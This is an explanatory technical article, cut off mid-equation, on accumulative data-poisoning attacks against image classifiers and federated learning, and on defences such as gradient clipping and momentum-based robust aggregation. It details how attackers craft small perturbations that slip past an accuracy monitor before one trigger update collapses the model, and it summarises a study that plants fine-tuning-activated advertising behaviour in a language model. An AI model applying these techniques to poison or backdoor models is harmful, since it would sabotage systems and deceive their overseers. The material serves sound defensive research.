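# Data Poisoning by Many Small Perturbations: How the Effect Accumulates and How It Can Be Detected

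## Training data, perturbation budgets and models that keep learning

In data poisoning, an attacker changes part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when an attack targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Two years later, researchers designed an attack that padded spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on those messages began to reject legitimate mail too.

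Anyone who opened one of those messages could have seen that it was odd. In later work on images, the attacker may change each training image only slightly and must keep its label correct, so any damage has to come from many small changes that push the model in the same direction. Researchers who study such attacks try to work out how small changes add up and what a defender can miss when each change is limited.

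### One step of training

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. The scores depend on numbers inside the model called parameters, which training adjusts. The simplest case is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It multiplies each pixel value by its own weight and adds up the products. A positive total *s* means class +1.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. A common choice for the linear classifier is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), where *s* is the score and *y* is the correct label. A score of 2 on an image labelled +1 gives a loss of 0.13, and the same score on an image labelled −1 gives 2.13.

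The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. Training lowers the loss by moving every parameter a little way against its entry. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too long, so the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, uses one small group of images at a time, called a batch. One step is

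θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − β ∇L(Sₜ; θₜ)

where θ stands for the parameters, Sₜ for the current batch, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and β for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

For the linear classifier, this gradient is a multiple of the image. Each training step adds a small multiple of the image to the weights if the label is +1 and subtracts one if the label is −1. Anything an attacker has added to the image goes into the weights with it. In a deep network the effect is less direct, but the training images still affect the parameters only through gradients.

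### Fixed training sets and data streams

Most research on poisoning assumes a fixed training set. The training program shuffles the images, passes through them many times (each pass is an epoch) and stops. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the attacker then has to finish altering the data before training begins and cannot choose the order in which the altered batches reach the model.

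In a data stream, by contrast, examples arrive in order and update a model that is already in use, such as a recommendation system that learns from its users' feedback. An altered example influences every later version of the model, so its position matters. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, tested this with linear classifiers and found that attackers who exploited the order did significantly more damage than attackers who ignored it. Unlike the attacker described above, theirs could alter only a limited number of examples but could change each one almost without restriction, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of small changes.

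Experiments on data streams usually start with a burn-in phase, in which the model trains on clean data before the attacker can interfere. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Pang and colleagues ran this phase for 40 epochs, or 20,000 updates with 100 images each. The percentage of poisoned data therefore depends on whether the burn-in phase is counted. If an attacker then alters every image for two epochs, the altered images make up all of the data in those epochs but only 2/42, or 4.76%, of all the data the model has trained on. When 10% of a fixed training set is poisoned, the share is 10% in every epoch.

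Careful inspection of every incoming image takes computation, so a service that has to update quickly may skip it. Pang and colleagues assume a less demanding safeguard, a background monitor that measures accuracy or a similar score and stops training if that score falls sharply. This is a reasonable safeguard against crude attacks. NIST considers poisoning that lowers general accuracy usually detectable this way, but notes that it may be discovered later than one would like, during testing or use. The monitor can react only after an update has done visible harm. Accumulative poisoning exploits this delay by preparing a model that still looks healthy to fail after one later batch.

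### What the attacker wants and knows

An availability attack lowers a model's accuracy in general. The names vary: Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, write of delusive attacks, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, of untargeted ones. On a fixed set the attacker's problem is

maximise L(S_val; θ*) over the permitted changes P, where θ* minimises L(P(S_train); θ).

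The attack can be written as two nested optimization problems. The inner problem is training, which finds the parameters θ* that best fit the altered data P(S_train). In the outer problem, the attacker looks for alterations that make those parameters do badly on S_val, a separate set of unaltered images. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every alteration the attacker considers. When the model learns from a stream of data, the inner problem shrinks to one update or a short run of them, which is much easier to calculate.

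A targeted attack changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a pattern, such as a small patch in one corner, which the attacker later places on images shown to the finished model. The attacker must therefore control some of those images as well as training data. The trigger batch of an accumulative attack is training data that does its damage during training and, despite its name, contains no such pattern for later use.

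Many of these attacks are clean-label, meaning that the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. For example, a slightly altered photograph of a truck is still labelled "truck". This restriction is realistic when someone other than the attacker does the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared database but antivirus software labels it. "Clean" on its own means unaltered, so the term doesn't apply to a poisoned image even if its label is correct.

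How much the attacker knows matters at least as much. A white-box attacker can read the current model's parameters and so calculate how a given change to an image would affect the next update. Some papers assume much more. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the whole data stream in advance, along with any defences. The fully-online attacker in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) knows the stream only up to the present and can insert examples only at positions fixed beforehand. NIST calls white-box assumptions very strong but defends them as a way to test systems against the worst case. An attack that succeeds under these assumptions shows that a weakness exists, but an outsider might not be able to find it.

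Federated learning gives participants white-box access by design, because many devices train a shared model together and a server sends them the current parameters at every round. The devices keep their images and return gradients, which a dishonest participant can falsify. Gradients have no pixels and cannot be inspected by eye, so experimenters limit the size of the gradient instead of the pixel changes. Pang and colleagues tested both manipulated gradients and altered images, but results for manipulated gradients are not evidence of what slightly altered images can do.

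### The perturbation budget

Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any one of these values may change. Papers usually rescale the values to between 0 and 1 and write the budget as a fraction. A budget of 8/255 allows 8 brightness steps up or down, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. With 16/255, the range is 104 to 136. Some experiments use a budget of 0.1, which is 25.5 steps.

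This kind of limit is called a bound on the l-infinity norm, which is the size of the largest single entry in a list of changes. Moving one value in an image by 16 steps therefore gives the same l-infinity norm as moving every value by 16 steps.

Researchers adopted the limit as an imperfect stand-in for visual similarity. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it for changes to images shown to already trained models and left more comprehensive measures of similarity to later research. Whether people miss changes of this size is an empirical question.

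The standard way to find an effective perturbation within the budget is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes a gradient with respect to the pixel values, instead of the model's parameters as in training, to find whether brightening or darkening each value would serve the attack. The attacker then moves every value a small fixed amount in the useful direction, resets any value that has passed the limit to the limit, and repeats from the new image. Pang and colleagues used 100 rounds with steps of one fiftieth of the budget. With a budget of 16/255, each step is about a third of a brightness level, and 100 steps are enough to move a value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

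There is good evidence that this search works well for its original purpose, fooling a model that has finished training. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached very similar losses almost every time. They conjectured that other methods using only gradients would not do significantly better. Poisoning is harder because the alteration must damage a later model's answers on other images. The evidence therefore applies only partly to poisoning, and an attack may fail because the search was poor.

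### Why a small limit per pixel need not mean a small effect

The effect of a perturbation budget depends on how many values it applies to. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 of the images used for training. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes of 600 images each. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains over 600,000 colour images of digits, also 32 × 32 pixels. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values.

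Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the basic argument for a linear model. Suppose that the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the score rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 16/255, the change is

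3,072 × 0.01 × 16/255 ≈ 1.93.

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most contributions cancel. The typical change then grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 16/255 ≈ 0.035.

For example, if the linear classifier gives an image a score of 2, the probability of class +1 under the logistic loss is 88%. Randomly moving each pixel value up or down by 16 steps changes that probability by less than half a percentage point. Changes of the same size aligned against the weights lower the score to 0.07 and the probability to 52%. These figures ignore pixels too close to black or white to move the full 16 steps.

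The size of the aligned effect depends on the assumed weights. If a model for larger images had proportionally smaller weights, the effect would not grow with image size. The ratio of the aligned effect to the chance effect depends less on the weights. When they are all the same size, the ratio is √*n* whatever that size is, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 28 for MNIST.

The direction of a change also matters in real, nonlinear networks, including in what they learn from altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and then showed it digits altered along the gradient with a budget of 0.25. It misread 89.4% of them. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images lowered the error only to 86.2%, while adding changes along the gradient lowered it to 17.9%. A poisoner hopes to harm a model with small, aligned changes like those that strengthened this one.

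Small perturbations can also add up across training images. Each training step on the linear classifier adds a multiple of the image to the weights, so a faint pattern repeated in 10,000 images of one class builds up roughly in proportion to the number of images. Random patterns build up with the square root of that number, which makes their total about a hundred times smaller. In a deep network, the gradient changes after every update, so an attacker has to choose perturbations that keep pushing the weights in a consistent direction.

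A defender who measured the largest pixel change would get 16 brightness steps for both the aligned pattern and the random one. On a data stream, the defender usually cannot make even this measurement, because they receive the altered image without the original to subtract from it.

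## How changes to successive batches build up

Pang and colleagues derive the accumulative attack from a simpler case, a single poisoned update on a data stream.

### The effect of one update

Let θ be the parameters just before the update and *g* the gradient of the loss on the poisoned batch. Let *v* be the gradient of the loss on S_val, the unaltered images on which the attacker measures the damage. Training moves the parameters to θ′ = θ − β*g*. If the step is short, the validation loss afterwards is approximately

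L(S_val; θ′) ≈ L(S_val; θ) − β (*v* · *g*).

The inner product *v* · *g* is the sum of the products of matching entries of *v* and *g*. If it is positive, training on the batch also lowers the validation loss, and if it is negative, training raises it. An attacker who can change only this batch therefore looks for pixel changes that make *v* · *g* as low as possible.

The approximation is first-order, so it keeps the term proportional to β and ignores higher powers of β. It also has harmless uses. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) adds up such terms over a training run to estimate how much each training example raised or lowered the loss on a given test example. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) studied methods that prepare a model to learn new tasks from a few examples. They showed that these methods raise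 the inner product between the gradients of different batches from the same task, so that a step on one batch also helps with the other. Accumulative poisoning instead lowers the inner product between the gradients of different batches.

An attacker can do little with a single batch. The batch cannot affect the validation gradient *v*, which depends only on the current parameters and the validation images, and the perturbation budget limits how far the batch gradient *g* can turn. After a clean burn-in phase, the two gradients also tend to point in roughly the same direction because both come from the same kind of images, and a poisoned batch has to overcome that agreement before it does any harm. An attacker who poisons many successive batches may gradually lower accuracy, but the monitor can detect the decline.

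### What earlier online attacks optimised

Pang and colleagues call earlier online attacks greedy, meaning that the attacker chooses each poisoned batch to lower accuracy as much as possible at that step. That description fits the simple attack they use for comparison, but not Wang and Chaudhuri's work, which they cite for it and where the attacker plans over the whole stream.

Wang and Chaudhuri define two objectives. In the semi-online setting, the attacker maximises the error of the final classifier, f(w_T), where w_T is its weights after the last of T updates. In the fully-online setting, the attacker maximises the sum f(w₁) + … + f(w_T), because people use the classifier throughout. Since this attacker knows the stream in advance, they can use the chain rule of calculus to calculate how changing one early example alters every later update. One of the paper's three search methods is greedy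 in a different sense. It repeatedly adjusts whichever example currently has the largest gradient, but that gradient already takes the later updates into account.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the future. Their attacker pays a cost at every step,

λ × (harm still to be achieved) + (size of the perturbation),

and minimises the total over time, with later steps counting for less. The first part might be the distance between the model's parameters and the ones the attacker wants. A perturbation here has a price but no fixed limit. To plan, the attacker draws plausible future examples from the data seen so far, works out a series of changes, makes only the first of them, and plans again when the next example arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control.

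Planning ahead greatly reduced the attacker's total cost in a simulated task with 500 updates, in which the model had to find the centres of two clusters of numbers while the attacker tried to push the centres apart. The cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 for a greedy attacker, who minimised only the current step's cost. It fell to 1,265 for the planning attacker, close to the 1,256 of an attacker who knew the whole data stream in advance. The planner accepted a higher cost early on to make large changes, and later needed only small corrections to hold the model in place.

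So attacks that use early batches to set up a later gain existed before accumulative poisoning, but their objectives give the attacker no reason to hide. The fully-online sum and Zhang and colleagues' running cost both count harm at every step, so the attacker loses by delaying it. The semi-online objective counts only the final classifier, so it doesn't penalize a visible decline before the end.

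### Preparing the model for the trigger batch

Both *v* and *g* depend on the parameters. The attacker cannot set the parameters directly, but every earlier batch moves them a little. Pang and colleagues therefore make the earlier batches part of the attack. Write A for the alterations during the accumulative phase, A(θ) for the parameters at the end of it, and P(S_T) for the trigger batch. The objective is to

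minimise ∇L(S_val; A(θ)) · ∇L(P(S_T); A(θ)) over A and P,

subject to L(S_val; A(θ)) ≤ L(S_val; θ) + γ.

The attacker minimises the same inner product as before, now measured on the prepared model. The preparation may raise the validation loss by at most a tolerance γ, which the attacker sets low enough for the monitor to miss the change. The attacker may also leave the trigger batch unaltered and alter only the batches before it.

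The constraint applies to the loss at the current parameters, which the monitor measures. The objective is to increase the damage from the next update, which depends on how steeply the losses change around those parameters. A model with a normal loss therefore won't necessarily respond normally to a particular batch.

### A two-parameter example

A constructed model with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, makes this concrete. Suppose that

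validation loss = ½(*a*² + *b*²),

trigger-batch loss = ½(*a*² + 50(*b* − 0.2)²),

and that the learning rate is 0.1. The validation gradient is (*a*, *b*) and the trigger-batch gradient is (*a*, 50(*b* − 0.2)). At the points (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1) the validation loss is the same, so a monitor cannot tell the two models apart. The table shows what happens after one update on the same trigger batch.

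| Starting point | Validation loss before | Inner product | First-order estimate of loss after | Actual loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.025 | −0.46 | 0.071 | 0.196 |

At (0.1, 0.2), the trigger batch's gradient is (0.1, 0) because *b* already has the value that fits the batch. The update lowers *a* slightly, and the loss falls. At (0.2, 0.1), the gradient is (0.2, −5). The update moves *b* from 0.1 to 0.6, and the validation loss becomes nearly eight times as large.

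The first-order estimate has the right sign but accounts for only 0.046 of the 0.171 rise. The other 0.125 comes from the β² term, which for this validation loss is half the squared length of the step. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* suggests testing the approximation by comparing the estimated change in loss with the actual change. The approximation clearly fails that test here because a learning rate of 0.1 is much too high for a loss as steep as the trigger batch's. The update moves *b* well past 0.2, so even the loss on the trigger batch rises, from 0.27 to about 4.

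The approximation can also fail to predict the damage. At (0, 0), the validation loss and its gradient are both zero, so the inner product is zero too, yet one update on the trigger batch raises the validation loss to 0.5. A low inner product is only a proxy for fragility, so an attacker who minimises it will not necessarily find the most fragile model. The measured fall in accuracy after the trigger batch is better evidence that the attack works.

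### Two aims for every altered batch

The attacker still has to decide how to change each batch on the way. In round *t* a clean batch Sₜ arrives, the attacker replaces it with Aₜ(Sₜ), and the model makes an ordinary update. The same first-order reasoning applies to this update, but the attacker now has two quantities to lower. One is the loss on the clean batch, which keeps the model accurate. The other is the inner product *v* · *g*, which makes it fragile. An update lowers a quantity most effectively when the batch's gradient points the same way as the gradient of that quantity. Pang and colleagues add the two gradients together and choose the altered images to maximise

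∇L(Aₜ(Sₜ); θₜ) · [∇L(Sₜ; θₜ) + λ ∇(*v* · *g*)].

The brackets hold a target direction. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to find pixel changes that turn the batch's gradient towards it.

When the weight λ is 0, the target is the clean gradient and training goes on more or less as usual. A larger λ makes the model fragile sooner, but also makes accuracy more likely to fall before the trigger batch arrives. In Pang and colleagues' experiments with manipulated gradients, a value of 0.02 worked well. This λ is unrelated to the λ of Zhang and colleagues, which weighs harm against perturbation size.

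That sounds negligible, but the gradient of an inner product can be very large. Nichol and colleagues give the formula in their analysis:

∇(*v* · *g*) = H_val *g* + H_trig *v*.

Each H is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast a gradient changes as the parameters move. In the two-parameter example, at (0.1, 0.2), the term weighted by λ is (0.2, 10), almost all of it from the factor of 50 in the trigger-batch loss. Suppose the clean batch has the same loss as the validation set, so its gradient is (0.1, 0.2). With λ = 0.02, the target direction is then (0.104, 0.4), whose *b* component is twice that of the clean gradient.

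If the attacker could produce exactly that gradient, one update would lower the inner product from 0.01 to −0.31, whereas an ordinary clean update would lower it to −0.17. The validation loss would also fall, from 0.025 to 0.017, so the monitor would record an improvement. The two aims are compatible at this point, but they conflict at (0.1, 0.05), where a lower *b* would improve accuracy and a higher *b* would increase fragility. Their opposing effects on *b* cancel there when λ is 0.01.

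Software for training neural networks can compute the required products involving second derivatives without writing out the full matrices, which saves computation. In a timing test with 100 images per batch and ten rounds of the pixel search, Pang and colleagues' method took 2.47 seconds per batch, compared with 2.33 seconds for ordinary poisoning.

The formula also contains an approximation that matters more than its speed. The attacker needs *v* and *g* at the end of the accumulative phase, when the trigger batch arrives, but those gradients depend on parameters that later batches have yet to change. Pang and colleagues use the current parameters θₜ instead and recompute everything in the next round, a step they describe as greedy. The approximation should be accurate near the end of the phase, when the parameters will change little further, and rough at the beginning of a phase that lasts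 1,000 updates. Zhang and colleagues' attacker instead simulates some of the later updates, which took far more computation even for models with a few dozen parameters.

This working version does not include the tolerance γ. The clean gradient helps maintain accuracy but does not guarantee it, so the experimenters stop the accumulative phase if accuracy drops below a chosen floor, such as 80% on CIFAR-10. The method also needs the trigger batch from the first round onward, because *g* is that batch's gradient. An attacker who supplies the batch already has it, but one who hopes to use other people's images would have to know which of them will arrive together, and when.

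### How gradient clipping limits the damage

In the example, much of the harm came from the length of the trigger update. Gradient clipping is a standard way to limit that length. If a gradient *g* is longer than a threshold *c*, the training program multiplies it by *c*/‖*g*‖, where ‖*g*‖ is its length. This shortens the gradient to length *c* without changing its direction.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proposed gradient clipping to handle gradients that sometimes grow suddenly, not to provide security. It recommended choosing the clipping threshold by looking at the average gradient length over many updates. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), clipping is now almost standard in training large language models. Many systems will therefore already have some protection against extreme updates, even if their developers never considered poisoning.

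At (0.2, 0.1), the trigger-batch gradient has a length of about 5. Clipping it to length 1 reduces the validation loss after the update from 0.196 to 0.039. The first-order part of the rise in loss shrinks by a factor of five, from 0.046 to 0.009, and the part in β² shrinks by a factor of 25, from 0.125 to 0.005. The parameter *b* ends at 0.2 instead of overshooting to 0.6. At (0.1, 0.2), the gradient has a length of only 0.1, so clipping doesn't change it.

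Clipping limits the size of each update but not the sum of many updates. The two starting points in the example are 0.14 apart, and a clipped update can move the model by up to 0.1. An attacker with full control of the direction could therefore move the model from one to the other in two updates without exceeding the threshold. Zhu and colleagues describe the same weakness in real models, where samples with small gradients can get past clipping during the accumulative phase. They also note that clipping slows training on clean data.

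Clipping the whole batch's gradient does not limit how much of it one example contributes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes a stricter variant that limits the absolute value of every entry in each example's gradient to κ. Adding *n* arbitrary examples can then change any entry of the summed gradient by at most *n*κ.

### Altering gradients instead of images

In federated learning, the attacker can skip the images. The server adds up the gradients Gₜⁿ that the participating devices, or clients, send in round *t*, and updates the shared model with the total:

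θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − β Σₙ Gₜⁿ.

The attacker again wants a strongly negative inner product at the time of the trigger and a validation loss within the tolerance, and the altered gradients again have to match a clean direction plus λ times the gradient of the inner product. But the attacker now chooses the gradients directly. For a given length, the total gradient has the largest inner product with the target direction when it points along that direction, so no pixel search is necessary. Pang and colleagues add random vectors to the individual gradients because a server might notice several clients sending identical ones.

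The experiments limit each altered gradient to a maximum size η. Without a limit the attack would be trivial, since one enormous gradient can wreck a model. η serves the same purpose as ε, the limit on changes to images, but a value of one can't be converted into a value of the other. Altering gradients directly also gives the attacker more freedom, because every direction is available and nothing has to look normal to a person, whereas an attacker who alters images can use only the gradients that slightly altered, correctly labelled photographs can produce. The paper's best-known result, a fall in accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% after one update, comes from altering gradients directly.

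Direct control also allows two tricks. The first is the reverse trigger, in which the attacker sends the trigger batch's gradient with its sign flipped. Because the gradients of the trigger batch and the validation set roughly agree after the burn-in phase, a reversed trigger update already raises the validation loss. The accumulative phase then has to strengthen the agreement between the two gradients, which is easier than reversing it. The image version has no obvious equivalent, since a small change to a correctly labelled photograph will not usually reverse its gradient.

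The other trick, the recovered offset, helps an attacker who controls only some of the clients. The attacker subtracts the sum of the honest clients' gradients from the total they want, and sends the difference. For example, if nine honest clients each send 1 for a single parameter and the attacker wants a total of 3, the tenth client has to send −6. The attacker must know the honest gradients, which is a lot to assume of one participant, and the value they send is conspicuously large.

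A size limit works better against this if the server clips each client's gradient before adding them up. With each gradient clipped to size η, a group of *M* dishonest clients can contribute at most *M*η to the total. If the server clips only the total, a single client can still determine its direction. The underlying weakness is that the server adds the gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, 2017) proved that no update rule based on a linear combination of the gradients, such as a sum or an average, can tolerate even one participant who sends arbitrary values.

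### How the attack differs from a backdoor

Accumulative poisoning resembles a backdoor attack in that both leave a model that behaves well until a trigger appears. A backdoored model has already learned its bad behaviour, and the attacker aims for a high loss on inputs that carry the trigger pattern. After the accumulative phase, a model may classify every image in the trigger batch correctly, but one training update on that batch makes it fail on ordinary images that the attacker never touched.

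The difference affects which defenses work. Freezing the parameters completely protects a prepared model, because the attacker has no further update to exploit, but it doesn't remove a backdoor. A search for suspicious input patterns might find a backdoor, but it would find nothing in a prepared model whose outputs are still normal.

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) later applied a similar idea to language models without a data stream. The attacker alters a model's parameters directly so that it behaves normally until someone fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further for a particular purpose. To do this, the attacker repeatedly simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning and adjusts the parameters so that the bad behaviour appears afterwards. The attacker does not choose the data used in the real fine-tuning, and the results varied greatly with the user's choice. One test aimed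 to make the small model Phi-2 insert an advertising phrase into its answers. The phrase appeared in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. It appeared in 65.3% after 2,000 steps on a set of mathematics problems, but in only 0.6% after the same number of steps on a general set of instructions.

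## What has been proved about small, repeated corruption

Suppose that a defender measures one number on every incoming training sample, and that on clean data this number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker adds 0.05 to it. A test on single samples with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 5.5% of the altered samples, which is hardly better than chance. The average of 10,000 samples varies much less, with a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Adding 0.05 to all 10,000 samples therefore shifts their average by 5 standard errors. A test on the average with the same false-alarm rate misses the attack less than once in 1,000 attempts.

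A model that learns this average is off by 0.05 in either case. Adding samples reduces the noise but does not change the shift.

The pooled test needs a trusted baseline. The calculation above assumes the clean mean is known. Estimating it from 1,000 trusted samples adds an error of about 0.03, so the shift of 0.05 is then only 1.5 standard errors. The trusted samples must also come from the same source as the stream, because new cameras or new users can shift a mean by 0.05 without any poisoning.

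Detection also takes more samples when the defender doesn't know which combination of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values the attacker shifted. Suppose that clean images vary independently in 3,072 directions, each with standard deviation 1, and that the attacker shifts one direction by 0.05. A defender who doesn't know which one can measure how many standard errors the sample average is from the clean mean in each direction, then add up the squares. For 10,000 clean samples, the total is about 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 78. The attack raises that average by 25. The defender would need roughly 157,000 samples for the attack to raise it by five standard deviations.

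Pooling samples cannot reveal the changes if they cancel out in the quantity the defender measures. For example, an attacker who brightens a region in cat pictures and darkens it in dog pictures can leave the overall mean unchanged. In accumulative poisoning, the pixel changes differ from image to image and share only their effect on the current model's gradient, so averaging the pixels may not reveal them.

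### Why a defence needs a history

The clearest proofs about hidden bias concern distributed training, in which computers called workers send gradients to a server, as in federated learning. Because a plain average cannot tolerate even one dishonest worker, researchers have proposed robust replacements, such as taking the median of each entry. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that these replacements have a limit of their own. If a rule ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds, there are training problems on which its final error is at least of order

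δσ²/μ,

where δ is the share of attackers, σ² the variance of the honest gradients and μ the curvature of the loss. Training for longer does not remove this error.

Attackers can hide a bias of about σ√δ in the average gradient without standing out from the noise in honest gradients. A constant bias *b* in the gradient moves the minimum by *b*/μ, so the model moves further when the loss is flatter (smaller μ). It also raises the loss by *b*²/2μ. Substituting σ√δ for *b* gives δσ²/μ up to a constant, which explains the form of the expression.

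The proof compares two problems, each with a single parameter. In the first, all workers are honest, and occasionally one draws an unusual example with a large gradient, which the model should learn from because it is genuine. In the second, honest workers never draw such examples, but attackers send gradients that imitate them. With enough attackers, about 32 for a run of 1,000 rounds, there is at least an even chance that both problems produce the same gradients in every round, differing only in who sent them. A rule that ignores the senders must then give the same answer to both problems, although the correct answers differ.

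With 20% attackers, the imitated gradients in this proof lie more than five standard deviations from the usual ones. The theorem is therefore about corruption that looks like ordinary variation, even if the corruption is large.

A record of senders would settle the matter. In the honest problem, all the workers take turns at sending the unusual gradient, while in the attacked one it always comes from the same group. Karimireddy and colleagues use this by having each worker send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

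mₜ = (1 − β) gₜ + β mₜ₋₁.

With β = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds. If an honest worker's gradients vary independently from round to round, averaging reduces their standard deviation to 7% of its original value but leaves a constant bias at full size. A bias of half a standard deviation, too small to detect in one round, is then about seven standard deviations of the average.

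Momentum exposes the bias, but the server needs a further step, called centred clipping, to remove it. The server measures how far each worker's average lies from the previous round's result and shortens any difference above a set length before combining them. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with centred clipping, the average squared gradient falls towards zero at a rate of √(σ²(1/*n* + δ)/*T*) for *n* workers and *T* rounds. Their proof covers up to 10% attackers and contains a constant of 4,000, which they did not try to reduce, so it gives the rate at which the error falls but a poor estimate of the error in any particular run.

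They also trained a standard image network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of whom 5 were attackers in most tests. Momentum generally improved every robust rule they tried. Centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers, even against two attacks designed to hide within the normal variation among honest workers' gradients. Some of the older rules did damage even without an attacker, because rules that discard unusual gradients can also discard rare classes. On a version of MNIST where half of the images belonged to one class and a quarter to another, median-based rules learned only those two classes, which limited accuracy to 75%.

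The impossibility proof uses a convex loss with one parameter. The convergence proof does not require convexity, so it is closer to the case of deep networks, but it does require a gradient that changes smoothly, and many image networks have units that switch on and off abruptly. It also assumes that all honest workers draw from the same data. The larger limitation for image poisoning is that the attackers in these proofs may send any gradient, so the lower bound may overstate what an image poisoner can do.

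### Attackers who change identity

Momentum helps here only if the same workers are dishonest in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if the dishonest workers can change between rounds, their lower bound applies to all algorithms, including those that use information from earlier rounds. They suggest registering participants in advance.

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, studied how much a defence can tolerate workers switching between honest and malicious behaviour. In their method, each worker usually computes a few gradients per round and occasionally many. The server combines the workers' results robustly at different batch sizes and corrects the bias using the difference between the results for a large batch and one half its size. If that difference is larger than noise in honest workers' gradients would explain, the server drops the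 correction. Each update uses only gradients from its own round, so corrupted gradients from earlier rounds are not carried into it.

Training provably still converges if the number of rounds in which attackers change partway through grows more slowly than the total number of rounds, *T*. With up to about √*T* such rounds, it converges as fast as with fixed attackers. For 10,000 rounds, that means on the order of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof requires that the noise in every honest gradient never exceed a fixed limit. There is also an attack on worker momentum that requires only about √*T* switches between attackers.

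Dorfman and colleagues ran an experiment on MNIST with 17 workers, 8 of them attackers who reversed the sign of their gradients. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when new attackers took over every 100 rounds. With β = 0.9, which averages over about 10 rounds, training still went well when the attackers changed every 20 rounds. Dorfman and colleagues' method was stable even when the attackers changed every 5 rounds, but in one CIFAR-10 test with few attackers at a time, momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better.

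Identity also matters when only some participants report in each round. If a server picks 10 clients at random from a large population with 20% attackers, the attackers will outnumber the honest clients in about 6 of every 1,000 rounds. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, showed that existing defences fail in such rounds. Their server stores the last momentum of every client, which requires knowing which client is which, and includes the absent clients' momentum in each update so that attackers remain a minority. With 20% attackers and 10% participation, their method was the most accurate of those they tested on CIFAR-10.

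A running average per worker is impossible on a stream of anonymous samples, because each image in effect comes from a worker who appears only once. The training program can still average the gradients of whole batches over time, but that average mixes clean and poisoned samples, so the bias remains and there is no clean average to compare it with. The impossibility result does not carry over exactly, because an attacker limited to 8 brightness steps may be unable to imitate honest gradients. Still, it suggests that a history helps only if it contains something that persists, such as user accounts or a saved model from before the attack.

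### When constant shifts rule out a guarantee

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models that learn one task after another without access to the earlier data. Each update minimises the loss on the new task plus a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters.

They classify attacks along three axes. The attacker poisons either a fixed number of tasks or a constant share of them as the total, *T*, grows. The size of the perturbation, measured as the expected sum of its squared entries over a task, is either bounded, meaning here that it grows more slowly than *T*, or unbounded. The perturbation's mean is either non-zero, which makes the perturbation a shift, or zero. The table gives their results. Convergence there means that the model's excess error falls to zero as tasks accumulate.

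| Tasks poisoned | Size | Perturbation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Constant share | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No guarantee of convergence |
| Fixed number | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Convergence with task-to-task verification |
| Constant share | Bounded | Not shifted | Convergence, faster with an adapted penalty |

The top row is the one closest to small, repeated changes, and its proof is short. Suppose that the model has to learn one number and that each task supplies one noisy measurement of it. The attacker adds a constant Δ to every measurement. The updated estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate, with weight *c*, and the new measurement, with weight 1 − *c*. If *m* is the expected error, then

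mₜ − Δ = c (mₜ₋₁ − Δ),

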